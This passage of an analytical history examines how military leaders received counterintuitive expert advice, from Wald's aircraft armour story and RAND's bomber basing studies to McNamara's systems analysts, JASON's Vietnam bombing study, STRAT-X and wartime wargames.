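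This is more careful than the advice to put armour where there are no holes. Wald warned that if all the hits on returning aircraft are in one area, hits elsewhere may always be fatal, or the enemy may never hit the aircraft anywhere else. Damage to the survivors cannot show which is true, so someone has to find out separately where the shots land, either from the known spread of the guns or by firing dummy bullets at an aircraft.

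In the example, engine hits would cause about 70 per cent of the losses, so the engines are an obvious place to start. Even if that estimate is correct, a designer would also need to know what the armour weighs and how many of the hits it would stop before deciding where to put it.

### Whether anyone received the armour advice

In *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, Casselman looked for the story's sources and found very few. The memoranda contain no recommendation to the military. W. Allen Wallis, who ran the Statistical Research Group, published a memoir of the group in 1980. It contains two short references to work on aircraft vulnerability, neither of which names Wald. Casselman reads the memoir as saying that the group's policy was to answer the questions it was asked and almost never advise on how to use the answers.

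Casselman later added a postscript because the statistician Stephen Stigler had pointed him to another passage by Wallis. Wallis recalled there that the military was inclined to protect the parts where returning aircraft had the most hits, and that Wald had developed his methods from the opposite reasoning. Wallis was in a position to know, so this is good support for the first half of the story. But he was writing decades later, and he does not say in the passage that Wald advised any commander about armour, or that anyone followed such advice.

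Casselman found no wartime document showing that commanders received or followed such advice. According to CNA's note on Wald, analysts used his method on data from the wars in Korea and Vietnam. This is evidence that other analysts found his work useful, but not that anyone moved the armour on a bomber in 1943.

The lack of documents is only weak evidence against the story, because few of the group's papers survived in private hands. Wallis kept a box of them at home and gave it to Phil DePoy of CNA around 1980. DePoy judged most of the contents not worth preserving and saved only Wald's memoranda. Wallis also wrote a wartime note called *Uses for Aircraft Vulnerability Figures*, which is the most likely place to find a recommendation. Casselman did not know whether the note still exists. Some of the group's records are in the US National Archives, so someone could still find evidence that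 officers received the advice.

### The same story about Blackett

Other versions change the people involved. In Cook's *Selection bias and bombers* (2008), Wald advises the British. Isegoria reproduces a version in which Bomber Command surveys its returning aircraft and plans to armour the most heavily damaged areas, until Blackett's team recommends armouring the untouched ones.

The version with Blackett is doubtful because he led the scientists at Coastal Command and then at the Admiralty, while Bomber Command had its own section under Dickins. That section did study the vulnerability of aircraft, and one of its members may have noticed the same bias independently. But more likely, writers attached a good story to a famous name. The British versions therefore add almost nothing to the evidence that commanders took the advice.

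### Using such stories as evidence

A story about successful advice combines four claims, each of which needs its own evidence: an analyst reached a surprising result, a commander heard it, the commander changed a decision because of it, and the new decision was better. Wald's memoranda are excellent evidence for the first claim, since anyone can redo the calculation, but not for the other three. The Cabinet minutes, as Cox describes them, show that ministers heard the case against sending fighters, but they cannot show whether a graph persuaded anyone. Britain's later victory in the Battle of Britain does not prove that the decision was right.

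If twenty websites all copied the armour story from the same recollection, together they are no more reliable than that recollection. Differences between retellings are more informative than their number. If the scientist, the air force and the country change while the counterintuitive advice stays the same, people are probably repeating the story for its lesson without checking the history.

The retellings of both stories also give one unconventional adviser all the credit and make the response seem quicker and more complete than the documents support. The fighter story leaves out Newall and the Cabinet's change of mind, and the armour story turns a set of equations into an order to fit armour. The documents support one partial adoption, of advice that Newall also backed, and one case in which nobody has yet found a recommendation for a commander to accept or refuse. Someone relying on the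 retellings might count both as cases of leaders adopting counterintuitive advice.

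## RAND's cost models and the Air Force, 1950 to 1956

Several of RAND's early reports to the US Air Force survive, so RAND's recommendations are easier to establish than Wald's on armour. No war tested RAND's advice, though, so it is harder to judge whether it was right.

Edwin Paxson, a mathematician who led RAND's first big study of bombing, called his work "systems analysis" to distinguish it from the narrower analysis of wartime operations, according to RAND's *Project AIR FORCE 1946-1996* (1996), a collection of staff essays. His team had no combat records to use because nobody had ever attacked the Soviet Union with atomic bombs.

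The team also had to choose an objective and a measure of cost. A planner comparing two future bomber forces can count the cost in dollars, aircraft or airmen, and which force looks better may depend on the measure. RAND's staff came to call this the *criterion problem*, and they learned from Paxson's study how much it mattered.

### Paxson's cheap bombers

The Air Force asked for the study in 1949, shortly after the first Soviet atomic test. *The Cold-War Origins of the Value of Statistical Life (VSL), Part II* (Banzhaf 2020) describes the method. The team modelled each encounter between bombers and Soviet defences as a game, then combined the results with hundreds of equations covering fighters, supplies and bases. It compared more than 400,000 combinations of bombs and bombers to find the one that would do the most damage with a fixed budget and a fixed amount of fissile material (the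 uranium or plutonium in the bombs).

In 1950, RAND advised the Air Force to attack with large numbers of cheap propeller-driven bombers, many of them decoys without atomic bombs. Soviet defences would shoot down a great many, but enough would get through. The Air Force wanted fast new jets. Many of its generals had been pilots, and they were furious, partly because RAND's model gave no weight to the lives of the crews.

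To see how much that omission could matter, suppose each bomber has a crew of five, the Air Force needs 100 bombers to reach their targets, and every other bomber it sends is shot down on the way.

| | Jets | Propeller bombers |
|---|---|---|
| Price of each | $4 million | $1 million |
| Share that reach the target | 80% | 40% |
| Number needed | 125 | 250 |
| Total price | $500 million | $250 million |
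| Airmen lost | 125 | 750 |

The propeller force costs half as much as the jet force but loses 625 more men. Choosing the jets means paying an extra $250 million to save those men, or $400,000 each, so the better force depends on whether the Air Force would pay that much. Including the cost of training replacements hardly changes the result. Jack Hirshleifer, a RAND economist who criticised the study in a 1950 memorandum, used an illustrative figure of $10,000 a man, which would add only $7.5 million to the cost of the propeller force.

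According to Hounshell's *The Cold War, RAND, and the generation of knowledge, 1946-1962* (1997), the study also assumed a single strike. If a bomber will fly only once, there is little reason to pay for one that can survive. In the example, the propeller force delivers twice as many bombs per dollar as the jets on the first strike. If the survivors keep flying and the loss rates stay the same, the jets will have delivered slightly more bombs per dollar after five strikes, even if the calculation assigns no value to the crews' lives.

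Hirshleifer found that the limit on fissile material also distorted the results. The model assumed a large budget but few bombs, so once every bomb had an aircraft to carry it, the remaining money could go only to decoys. An air force planning years ahead could have bought more fissile material instead. Hounshell writes that the study totally ignored how small the American stockpile was. Hirshleifer's complaint is better evidence than Hounshell's statement, and it indicates that the model did include a limit, though that limit may have been well above the real stockpile.

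CSBA, a defence research institute in Washington, judges that the Air Force "rightly rejected" the advice. That seems correct. Some officers may simply have wanted faster aircraft, as Hounshell's account suggests, and might have rejected even a good study. But the objection about crews was specific and affected the comparison on which the recommendation rested, so the study could not show that the cheap bombers were better. Whether the jets were worth their price remained an open question.

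### What RAND changed

RAND's leaders recognised that they might not get to do another major study after their first. Paxson's assistant, Edward Quade, quickly produced a narrower study that compared only bomber types, used the Air Force's own plan of attack and allowed for several strikes. Edward Barlow, who led the next big project, on air defence, cut his proposal from 100 pages to 16. In 1950 he warned that analysts tend to leave out whatever they cannot yet measure. When the results were ready, RAND (1951) circulated a list of the study's main assumptions and invited the Air Force to scrutinise them.

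The economists meanwhile argued about how to count lives. Hirshleifer thought there must be some limit to what the country would spend to save an airman, and that planners should use it, "cold-blooded as it may sound". In 1951 he and five colleagues, including Charles Hitch, proposed more modestly that analysts work out the cheapest force for each level of casualties and let the Air Force choose among them. In the example above, analysts would present both forces and point out that the jets cost an extra $400,000 for each life saved.

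This approach leaves the moral judgement to the people responsible for it, but it also weakens the advice. The six economists pointed out that any choice the Air Force made would imply a price for lives. If designers knew that price early, they could look for the best force instead of offering a list. According to Acquisition Talk's *B-52 Development and Defense Lessons from Armen Alchian* (2018), Alchian, one of the six, also argued that systems analyses only work out the implications of the information fed into them and do not generate decisions.

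The air defence study also failed to produce a general method for planning air warfare, and RAND stopped looking for one. It turned to narrower questions, such as where the Air Force should base its bombers.

### Four ways to base a bomber

In 1951 the Air Staff asked RAND to help choose new overseas bases. The B-47, the main jet bomber of the 1950s, could only reach targets up to 1,750 nautical miles away without refuelling, and bases in the United States were 3,300 to more than 6,000 miles from the Soviet industrial heartland. The Air Force's plan for 1956 was to keep most of its roughly 1,600 B-47s (including reconnaissance versions) at home in peacetime and move them to about 70 overseas bases when war began.

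General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force chief of staff, had made the case for nearby bases to Senate committees. RAND's *Campaign Time Pattern, Sortie Rate, and Base Location* quotes him as saying that a bomber that had to refuel in the air two or three times would fly two or three missions a month instead of 15 or 20. The Air Force would then need to be five or six times as large.

The mathematical logician Albert Wohlstetter led the RAND team. Its full report, *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (R-266; Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues, 1954), compared four arrangements.

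| Wartime arrangement | Modelled cost | Modelled losses on the ground |
|---|---|---|
| Bombers based overseas, close to the Soviet Union | Over 50% more than a wing based in the US | Most of the force, from a few atomic bombs per base |
| Bombers based overseas, farther back | Similar | Still higher than for bombers based in the US |
| Bombers based in the US, refuelled in the air | 3.2 times the cost of a campaign with ground refuelling | 75–85% without adequate warning, under 20% with it |
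| Bombers based in the US, refuelled on the ground overseas | About 15% more than a wing based in the US | As above, plus a small risk at the refuelling bases |

The loss figures for the United States assume that the Soviets aim 120 atomic bombs at the bomber force.

The team preferred ground refuelling, in which the Air Force would keep its overseas bases but bombers would land there only to take on fuel. A bomber that flew a mission every four days and spent three hours at a refuelling base each time would be there about 3 per cent of the time, so an attack at a random moment would probably miss it. A bomber stationed at the base would be exposed whenever it was not flying, and it could rarely escape because most overseas bases would have very little warning.

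R-266 supported Vandenberg's view that refuelling in the air was expensive. Each extra tanker extends a bomber's range by less than the one before, so costs rise steeply with distance. Using tankers to extend the B-47's reach to 3,600 miles tripled the system's cost, and extending it to 5,200 miles multiplied the cost by ten. Tanker routes from the United States also approached the Soviet Union from the north, where the Soviets could concentrate their fighters. Refuelling at overseas bases let bombers come from the south as well, often in darkness. The counterintuitive part of the advice was that bombers could use bases near the Soviet Union without being stationed there.

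This argument was much stronger than Paxson's because refuelling bases were cheaper and less vulnerable than overseas operating bases, so the Air Force did not have to decide how many dollars a bomber or its crew was worth. The team also took the type of bomber as given and required that crews have an acceptable chance of survival.

The weakest part of the study was its picture of the enemy. The team admitted having "no reliable knowledge of what Russian capabilities will be in 1956". But it calculated losses for a range of attacks, and refuelling bases were much cheaper to add than operating bases even without counting the danger of attack. The study depended less on one guess about Soviet strength than Paxson's had depended on a single strike.

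### Briefings and partial adoption

In 1952 Vandenberg asked RAND to speed up the work. The team finished a summary, R-244-S, in 1953 and briefed it throughout the Air Staff and at several commands, according to *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950's and 1960's*, which RAND issued in 1956 as a follow-up (R-290). The full report did not appear until April 1954, so many officers would have heard the argument months before they could read the details.

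Briefings suited this kind of advice. An officer who doubted the assumed number of Soviet bombs could ask how fewer would change the results, and the team had figures for one to five bombs per base. The analysts could also learn from the officers' questions which objections they still had to answer.

Good timing could help too. In 1952 the RAND physicist Ernst Plesset had a briefing on the hydrogen bomb ready when the Los Alamos weapons laboratory told the government the bomb was feasible. American Heritage's *Scientists At War* reports that nearly everyone cleared to hear it wanted to, and that Plesset briefed the secretaries of defence and state. But commanders could also avoid a briefing. One RAND team whose results challenged NATO strategy waited a week in Paris before the supreme commander reluctantly let them present.

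Officers on the Air Staff and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers, helped with the research for the base study. In September 1953 an Air Staff committee completed its own analysis of the study. RAND later listed the committee's report among several that found that a feasible attack on SAC would be devastating. The committee's analysis probably counted for more with sceptical officers than another RAND briefing, because it came from the Air Force's own staff.

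The solution also met opposition. Air Force planners had implicitly assumed they would have enough warning to launch their bombers first, and had paid more attention to reaching targets than to surviving an attack. In RAND's anniversary essays, the analyst Carl Builder recalls that the solution was unpopular with many in the Air Force, and that the researchers made themselves even more unpopular by pressing it aggressively. SAC would have had to change its war plans the most.

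By April 1954 the Air Force had partly adopted RAND's advice, and R-266 reports that its recent programmes included refuelling bases for some wings of medium bombers. It is uncertain how much of this was due to RAND. R-266 attributes the changes in the Air Force's plans to the growing Soviet stockpile of atomic weapons. Under the old programme, heavy bombers were also already meant to start from home and use overseas bases only for staging, so RAND was partly urging the Air Force to extend its own method to the B-47.

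This admission is fairly good evidence because it reduces the credit due to RAND. But it also helped RAND persuade officers, who would accept the advice more easily if their own plans were already moving that way. And by 1954 the team had been giving briefings for some time, so it may have caused some of the changes it described. RAND probably hastened a change that the Soviet bomb would eventually have forced on the Air Force.

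The anniversary essays give RAND a larger role and alter its advice. Builder writes that the Air Force would have had to rely more on aerial tankers, although R-266 found that relying on them was far too expensive. His colleague James Digby writes that the team recommended protecting the bombers with hardened structures. But *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960* (Wohlstetter and Hoffman, 1954) states that the base study had rejected such shelters for the 1950s. Digby seems to have merged the base study with the team's later work on missiles.

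### Missiles, shelters and the 1956 report

Wohlstetter and Hoffman wrote that paper in February 1954, two months before the full base study appeared. They concluded that all the defences the Air Force had planned or RAND had recommended for the 1950s would be useless against intercontinental missiles. Radar might give three minutes' warning, which "would barely permit even prayer". About 150 missiles could destroy more than 80 per cent of SAC's bombers.

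But the missiles of the time would be inaccurate, and shelters could exploit this. The chance that one missile destroys a single aircraft is roughly

P = 1 − 0.5^((R/C)²)

where R is the distance at which the explosion destroys the aircraft and C is the distance from the target within which half the missiles land. Wohlstetter and Hoffman expected C to be three nautical miles, or about 18,200 feet. A 500-kiloton bomb would destroy an unprotected bomber 17,400 feet away, so P is about 47 per cent. An underground shelter costing about $567,000 would reduce R to 3,600 feet and P to less than 3 per cent. Piloted bombers could aim much more accurately, so the same shelter would do less against them.

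RAND included shelters in R-290, which it sent to the Air Force in September 1956. The report recommended about 50 measures and priced the programme at about 5 per cent of planned spending on SAC and its defence. The measures could work far less well than RAND expected and still be worth the money. Suppose SAC paid for them by giving up 50 of 1,000 bombers. If 20 per cent of an unprotected force would survive an attack, the full force would have 200 bombers left. The smaller, protected force would have more left if just over 21 per cent of it survived.

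R-290 also shows that the Air Force still had not carried out much of the earlier advice. In 1954 the team had asked for more radar coverage, faster evacuation and the transfer of bombers from the edges of the country to the interior. Two years later, RAND reported that the warning network still had large holes, that many SAC units would get little or no warning, and that the force reacted too slowly even to evacuate. The Air Force had plans to address most of these problems, but RAND thought the plans did not do enough about any of them.

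RAND was arguing for a new programme, so it had a reason to emphasise what the Air Force had not yet done. But its Air Force readers could check claims about radar coverage and base locations against their own records. Together, the two reports suggest that the Air Force had been more willing to change how it used overseas bases than to protect its bombers at home.

RAND thought misleading wargames were part of the reason. In some, including games played at the highest levels, a Soviet attack devastated the United States but SAC still struck back, which reassured officers that their plans would deter an enemy. The organisers had usually decided in advance how much warning SAC would receive. A sensible enemy would try to reduce that warning by flying around or beneath the radar, but the Soviet side could seldom do this in the games.

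R-290 recommended committing less than $60 million immediately, mainly for research, testing and other work that would take a long time. Digby writes that the Air Force came to accept the need to protect its forces around 1960, when Henry Rowen, who wrote the base study with three others, argued for moving the Atlas missile from above-ground launchers to underground silos. Soon afterwards Rowen and Hitch took posts in the Pentagon under a new secretary of defence, Robert McNamara.

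## Systems analysis under McNamara: when analysts had the secretary's backing

Robert McNamara, who had been president of the Ford Motor Company, came to the Pentagon in January 1961 and recruited several RAND economists. Hitch took charge of the budget as comptroller. Alain Enthoven, who had joined RAND in 1956, became Hitch's deputy for systems analysis in 1961 and an assistant secretary in 1965, according to Enthoven's *Oral History Transcript* (1968).

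At RAND these analysts had advised the Air Force, which was free to ignore them, but under McNamara they advised the man who approved its budget. Enthoven recalled in a mid-1980s interview in American Heritage, *Why the Military Can't Get the Figures Right*, that Air Force leaders had let RAND reach its own conclusions in return for keeping its advice confidential. Both sides were surprised when former RAND staff began using the same arguments on the secretary's behalf.

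Enthoven and Smith made the insiders' case in *How Much Is Enough?* (1971), arguing that the department most needed people outside the professional military who could weigh military decisions against their cost. Enthoven explained in the interview that officers, like surgeons and professors, prefer the methods they trained in, and that a new weapon such as the Polaris missile submarine had nobody to speak for it when admirals and generals bargained over money. This is a good argument for seeking a second opinion, but it does not show that the outside analysts' judgment would be better.

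### Recounting the Soviet divisions

During the 1950s Western governments believed the Soviet Army had 175 divisions ready to fight. NATO had about 25 in Central Europe. At seven to one, a conventional defence looked hopeless, so NATO planned to answer almost any attack with nuclear weapons.

*The Great Strategy Debate* (Kugler, 1991) describes how McNamara's staff tested the figure of 175 Soviet divisions, beginning with the cost of equipment. Fully equipping that many divisions would have cost about four times what the United States spent on its army, or as much as it spent on all its forces, and nobody thought the Soviet defence budget was that large.

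The analysts then compared the number of divisions with the number of soldiers. The whole Soviet Army had about two million men, so

2,000,000 ÷ 175 ≈ 11,400 men per division

Filling all 175 Soviet divisions to their full strength of 9,000 to 11,000 men each would have left almost nobody for supply, training or headquarters. By American standards, two million men would fill only about 40 divisions and their support. The Soviets used far fewer support troops, so they could certainly man more than 40, but not 175. Many of the divisions had to be partly empty until reservists arrived.

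Early in 1963 McNamara complained to the director of central intelligence that the official estimates were making allies despair of a non-nuclear defence. According to Bird and Bird's *CIA Analysis of the Warsaw Pact Forces*, a joint team from the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency then started from scratch, using early satellite photographs and documents copied by Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel who spied for the West. The team found between 115 and 135 divisions, of which 22 to 45 had few troops.

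The intelligence agencies had already revised their estimates somewhat on their own. Their 1962 estimate counted 145 Soviet divisions, 80 of them ready for combat, but expected 225 after a month's mobilisation. The joint team found no basis for the 125 extra divisions that earlier estimates had expected within 30 days. Rejecting those divisions was a bigger change than the new count of existing ones.

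McNamara's staff also worked out how many divisions could attack NATO, and how soon.

| | Earlier belief | Analysts' conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet divisions | 175, all ready | 115–135, some of them skeletons |
| Soviet and East European divisions available at once | – | about 57 |
| The same after reinforcement | – | 90–100 at most |
| Ratio of divisions at the start of a war | 7 to 1 | 2 or 3 to 1 |
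| Ratio of combat aircraft | nearly 3 to 1 | about equal |

Finally, the analysts compared the quality of the divisions. An American or West German division had about 16,000 men and much more support than a Soviet one. At first the analysts judged an American division to be worth 1.2 to 1.7 Soviet divisions. Later, after adding up scores for the firepower of each side's weapons, they raised the estimate to at least two and perhaps three.

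The conclusion depended heavily on this rating. With 57 divisions against NATO's 25, the Warsaw Pact (the Soviet Union and its allies) had an advantage of 2.3 to 1. If each NATO division was worth 1.5 Pact divisions, the advantage fell to 1.5 to 1, and if each was worth two, it almost disappeared. But the rating was much less reliable than the count of soldiers, because firepower scores are a crude measure, some West European divisions were weaker than American ones, and many of NATO's support units would have mattered only in a long war.

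McNamara concluded that NATO could afford a conventional defence if it expanded its forces moderately. That was probably right, though no war tested it. In 1962 he did not think NATO already had such a defence. Even in 1969 it could field only about 37 divisions after a month of mobilisation, although by its own studies it needed 50 to 60.

### How allies and generals received the recount

McNamara put the case for stronger conventional forces to NATO's ministers at Athens in the spring of 1962, when the analysis was still sketchy. The French were hostile. The British doubted that the two sides were as evenly matched as he suggested, and wanted forces that could hold out for a few days rather than the three months he had in mind. The West Germans worried that the United States was weakening its promise to defend them with nuclear weapons.

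According to Kugler, many European experts privately accepted McNamara's analysis, and their governments disputed the figures mainly because they feared that if NATO could fight without nuclear weapons, an American president might decline to risk New York to defend Hamburg. A more convincing count of Soviet divisions could not calm that fear and may have made it worse.

McNamara made more progress after he moved the discussion into private committees and, from 1965, offered the allies a part in nuclear planning. In 1967 NATO adopted *flexible response*, a strategy of resisting with conventional forces first and using nuclear weapons only as a later, deliberate step. France had blocked a similar draft in 1963, but by 1967 it had left NATO's military command. In practice, the allies followed only part of the advice. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Why NATO Needs a Conventional Defense*,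 they never fielded the forces the strategy required.

General Lyman Lemnitzer, who became NATO's supreme commander in 1963, wanted stronger conventional forces too, but he disagreed with McNamara's reduced estimate of the threat and feared that governments would use it as an excuse to spend less. Enthoven believed instead that exaggerating Soviet strength made governments think any effort was pointless. NATO's immediately available divisions in Central Europe rose from 17 in 1959 to 24 in 1969, but this is weak evidence that Enthoven was right, because much of the increase came from West German rearmament that NATO had agreed on in the 1950s.

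### The B-70 and the F-111

The B-70 was designed to fly higher and faster than any earlier bomber. The Air Force wanted a fleet of them, and LeMay, who became its chief of staff in 1961, was the leading advocate. President Kennedy and McNamara refused to put the B-70 into production, and the Air Force received only two experimental aircraft.

Enthoven's objection to the B-70 in the American Heritage interview followed the same reasoning as RAND's air base study. A fleet of B-70s on a few vulnerable bases might invite an attack. Polaris submarines and missiles in scattered concrete silos were more likely to survive and strike back. The B-70 would also be vulnerable to anti-aircraft missiles, and Enthoven's office expected it to cost considerably more than the Air Force said.

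The Air Force answered that commanders could launch bombers on a warning and recall them if it was false. Enthoven replied that the bombers would have to launch on a warning only because they were so vulnerable on the ground. His answer is strong because a president whose missiles can survive an attack has time to find out whether it is real. It does not address the risk of relying on missiles untested in nuclear war, but the United States kept its existing B-52 bombers as insurance.

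Enthoven is not a neutral source for the Air Force's arguments, and he said that the Air Force fought mainly through its supporters in Congress. Still, the decision looks sound given what was known at the time. A Soviet missile had shot down a high-flying American U-2 spy plane in May 1960, and the Air Force was already training its bomber crews to fly low, which the B-70 did badly.

McNamara's other famous dispute over an aircraft turned out worse. The Air Force wanted a long-range aircraft that could attack at low level, and the Navy wanted a fighter that could circle far from its carrier and shoot down approaching bombers. In 1961 McNamara ordered them to develop one aircraft, later called the F-111, expecting to save $1 billion. The following year he chose General Dynamics to build it, although the military evaluators preferred Boeing's design, partly because General Dynamics' Air Force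 and Navy versions had more parts in common.

The Navy's version of the F-111 became too heavy to operate well from carriers. The Navy and Congress abandoned it in 1968, and the Navy developed the F-14 instead. The F-111 therefore failed as a joint aircraft, but the Air Force's version was a useful bomber that stayed in service into the 1990s.

Professional experience mattered more in the second dispute, because naval aviators know better than a secretary of defense how heavy a carrier aircraft can be. A career spent flying bombers gives an officer little special insight into whether the country should deter an attack with bombers or submarines, which is a question of strategy and cost. The naval aviators' objection was still hard to judge, because the Navy also wanted its own aircraft and would probably have complained anyway. McNamara could have tested the objection by setting a firm weight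 limit at the start and agreeing to separate the two programmes if the Navy's version exceeded it.

### JASON and the bombing of North Vietnam

The United States began regular bombing of North Vietnam in March 1965, partly to stop men and supplies from reaching South Vietnam. In the summer of 1966 McNamara sponsored a study by JASON, a group of academic scientists who advised the government on defence. Nearly 50 scientists took part, and they concluded that the bombing had had no measurable direct effect on North Vietnam's ability to support the war in the South at its current level.

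This contradicted what most senior officers believed, though the Sigma wargames had already raised similar doubts. North Vietnam had little industry to bomb, and foreign aid helped replace what the bombs destroyed. *Bombing as a Policy Tool in Vietnam* (1972) later covered both points. It was a Senate Foreign Relations Committee staff study based on the Pentagon Papers, the Defense Department's secret history of the war.

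Spare capacity on the supply routes made the problem harder. If the routes can carry C tons a day and the forces in the South need only N, bombing has no effect on those forces until it removes more than

1 − N/C

of the capacity. Suppose the routes can carry 300 tons and the forces need 30. Bombers could destroy 80 per cent of the capacity and the troops would still receive everything they needed.

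JASON proposed an electronic barrier across the infiltration routes as an alternative. Aircraft would scatter small mines and acoustic sensors, and other aircraft would attack whatever the sensors detected. The scientists put the cost at about $800 million a year. McNamara accepted the idea within weeks and set up an organisation to build it. In October he advised President Johnson to build the barrier and stop increasing the bombing.

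Others were less sure. A prognosis from late 1966, printed in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1964–1968, Volume IV, Vietnam, 1966*, listed among its uncertainties whether the barrier would "make a major difference". The Joint Chiefs of Staff, in *An Evaluation of the Effects of the Air Campaign Against North Vietnam*, objected to judging the bombing by itself, because they regarded the fighting in the North, the South and Laos as a single war. They had a point, because JASON had asked whether bombing reduced the enemy's current effort, but bombing might also have prevented a larger one. But anyone making that argument needed some evidence of how much larger the effort would have been. Otherwise, no result could count against the bombing.

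The Air Force's own historians later agreed that the bombing had achieved little. The foreword to Van Staaveren's *Gradual Failure* (2002), an official history of the bombing in 1965 and 1966, states that the Air Force had never operated "with so many restraints and to so little effect". Many officers blamed the restraints and wanted to bomb more targets. They argued for this in August 1967 at hearings chaired by Senator John Stennis, and McNamara opposed it. Johnson then approved more targets, and a section title in *Pentagon Papers Part IV C 7 b*, "Senator Stennis Forces an Escalation", attributes the escalation to Stennis.

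The government therefore adopted JASON's barrier but refused to act on the group's finding. The department built a modified version, mostly sensors dropped along the trails in Laos, while the bombing of the North continued until 1968. Enough supplies still got through for North Vietnam to launch a large offensive in 1972. McNamara had stopped the B-70 because Kennedy agreed and the administration controlled the spending. He could not limit the bombing when the chiefs, an influential Senate committee and eventually the president wanted more of it.

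### Who controlled the losses

General William Westmoreland, the American commander in Vietnam, pursued a strategy of attrition on the ground. He aimed to reach a "crossover point", at which the enemy would lose soldiers faster than it could replace them. According to McNamara's *In Retrospect*, Westmoreland concluded in the spring of 1967 that his forces had reached it.

In May the Systems Analysis office published a paper arguing that attrition could not work if the enemy decided when to fight. The analysts had classified 56 firefights from 1966, using detailed accounts the services had sponsored. *A Systems Analysis View of the Vietnam War 1965-1972* (Thayer, 1975) reprints the paper with later ones and the Army's replies.

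| How the fight began | Fights | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy attacked American troops as they landed | 7 | 12.5% |
| Enemy attacked a defended American position | 17 | 30% |
| Enemy ambushed or surrounded a moving American unit | 13 | 23% |
| American unit ran into a hidden, prepared enemy position | 7 | 12.5% |
| American commander knew the enemy's position and strength | 3 | 5% |
| American unit ambushed the enemy | 5 | 9% |
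| Chance meeting | 4 | 7% |

In 44 of the 56 fights, or 79 per cent, the enemy attacked first or had the advantage of surprise. An Army study of different battles found that the enemy started 88 per cent of them.

The analysts also looked at reports on 77 American operations. Where the reports explained how enemy soldiers had died or been captured in ground fighting, 62 per cent of the losses came in fights the enemy had sought. But the reports left 5,858 of the 9,458 losses unexplained. Depending on how those occurred, the share for all losses could be anywhere from 21 to 83 per cent, so the firefights are better evidence.

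In a second paper, in September 1968, the analysts compared monthly figures from January 1966 to June 1968. The number of enemy attacks in a month correlated closely with deaths on both sides (0.91 for enemy deaths and 0.93 for American ones, where 1 is a perfect correlation). The number of large allied operations was almost unrelated to enemy deaths. The analysts also estimated that even at the very high loss rates of early 1968, the enemy had enough manpower to continue for at least three more years.

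The Army Staff answered the next month that a force which uses its initiative mainly to avoid combat is not trying to dominate the battlefield. It also objected, with good reason, that the analysts had counted each enemy attack separately but counted an allied operation only once, whether it led to one fight or a dozen. Such a crude measure of allied activity will show a weak relationship with enemy deaths even if the true one is strong. The number of days allied battalions spent on operations, a somewhat better measure, had a moderate relationship with enemy deaths.

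Extreme months, such as during the Tet offensive in early 1968, may also have strengthened the correlation with enemy attacks, so the second paper alone would not be convincing. But the Army's objection does not apply to the 56 firefights, which support the same conclusion.

The office sent these findings to the people they concerned in its monthly report, which had about 350 copies going to recipients including the White House, the CIA, the State Department and the headquarters in Saigon. In a survey in November 1968, 52 of 55 recipients called the report useful. The commander of the US Army in Vietnam had praised an earlier issue as "thoughtfully objective". But the report carried a disclaimer on its first page that it did not necessarily reflect the secretary's views, and readers could find it useful without changing anything they did.

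The analysis probably had more influence on the number of troops than on how they fought. In 1967 Westmoreland asked for up to 200,000 more, and Enthoven's office argued that the extra troops would do little to increase enemy losses. Johnson approved roughly a quarter of that number. The argument helped McNamara resist the request, but Johnson also wanted to avoid calling up the reserves. Westmoreland kept his strategy until he left Vietnam in mid-1968. Enthoven later said that Westmoreland did not think he needed scientific analysis of which operations worked.

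### STRAT-X, with the services taking part

Officers also worked on analyses of this kind. *Thinking About America's Defense* describes how the Pentagon's research director had Kent, then an Air Force brigadier general, compare ways of limiting the damage from a nuclear attack. Kugler describes a study of the same subject that McNamara's staff prepared with the services. It found that a large missile defense system would cost more than the department could afford, and that the Soviets could defeat it by adding a modest number of missiles. Johnson approved a limited system anyway in 1967.

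On 1 November 1966, McNamara ordered a broader study, STRAT-X, to find new ideas for where to base American missiles, because Soviet missiles were becoming a greater threat to them. Grier (2010), in *STRAT-X*, describes a nine-month study led by a civilian, Fred Payne, with military advisory groups overseeing it and companies such as Boeing contributing. Freeman Dyson also took part. The organisers told the team not to limit itself to weapons the services had recommended. The team considered about 125 ideas and examined nine closely, including tunnels, canals, trucks and submarines.

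The main measure was the cost per thousand pounds of payload that survived a Soviet attack and got through Soviet defences, taking into account what the Soviets would have to spend to stop that payload. Suppose a missile in a silo costs $10 million and half survive, while a missile on a submarine costs $30 million and 90 per cent survive. Each surviving missile then costs $20 million in silos and $33 million on submarines, so silos look better. But if the Soviets can cheaply improve their accuracy until only 10 per cent of the silos survive, the silo figure rises to $100 million and submarines look better. To avoid assuming a passive enemy, the team wrote one volume as if it were a staff paper for the Soviet defence minister.

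The study probably met less resistance than the B-70 decision because its terms excluded bombers, which the Air Force was most likely to fight over. The services could also change the proposals afterwards. The team had designed a slow, very quiet submarine with its missiles in canisters outside the hull, and considered bursts of speed unimportant. Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, told Congress that the submarine needed speed to escape. Navy analysts also thought external missiles too risky. The Navy instead built the much larger Trident submarine, with a more powerful reactor and its missiles inside the hull.

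The Navy's caution about the missiles was reasonable, since nobody had built such a system. Whether Rickover was right about speed is less clear, because no Trident submarine has had to escape an attacker in war. The Navy did adopt the study's broader advice to put longer-range missiles on quiet submarines that could hide in more of the ocean, and those submarines became a mainstay of the American nuclear force. The Air Force spent years developing another of the study's ideas, missiles that could move around on land, but never deployed them that way. The team had warned in 1967 that campers and other visitors might not want missile trucks on public land, and local opposition to such plans was intense in the 1970s and 1980s.

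## Wargames of the Second World War: Tokyo, Midway and Liverpool

The STRAT-X team wrote one volume from the Soviet side to avoid assuming a passive enemy. A wargame goes further by having a player who is trying to win make the enemy's decisions. Three games of 1941 and 1942 are famous for results that contradicted official plans or doctrine. One, in Tokyo, concerned a war with the United States, and another, aboard a Japanese battleship, rehearsed the attack on Midway. The third, in Liverpool, dealt with U-boats and was the only one that clearly changed what commanders did.

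### What a single game can show

Hanson (2016), in *Improving Operational Wargaming*, quotes the economist Thomas Schelling's remark that nobody, however rigorous, can list the things that would never occur to him. An opponent in a wargame can think of some of them. If the player commanding the enemy sails around a minefield that the planners thought had closed a strait, the planners learn of an enemy option from a single game. A game can also expose a false assumption, for example when the players discover that a plan needs the same tankers in two places at once.

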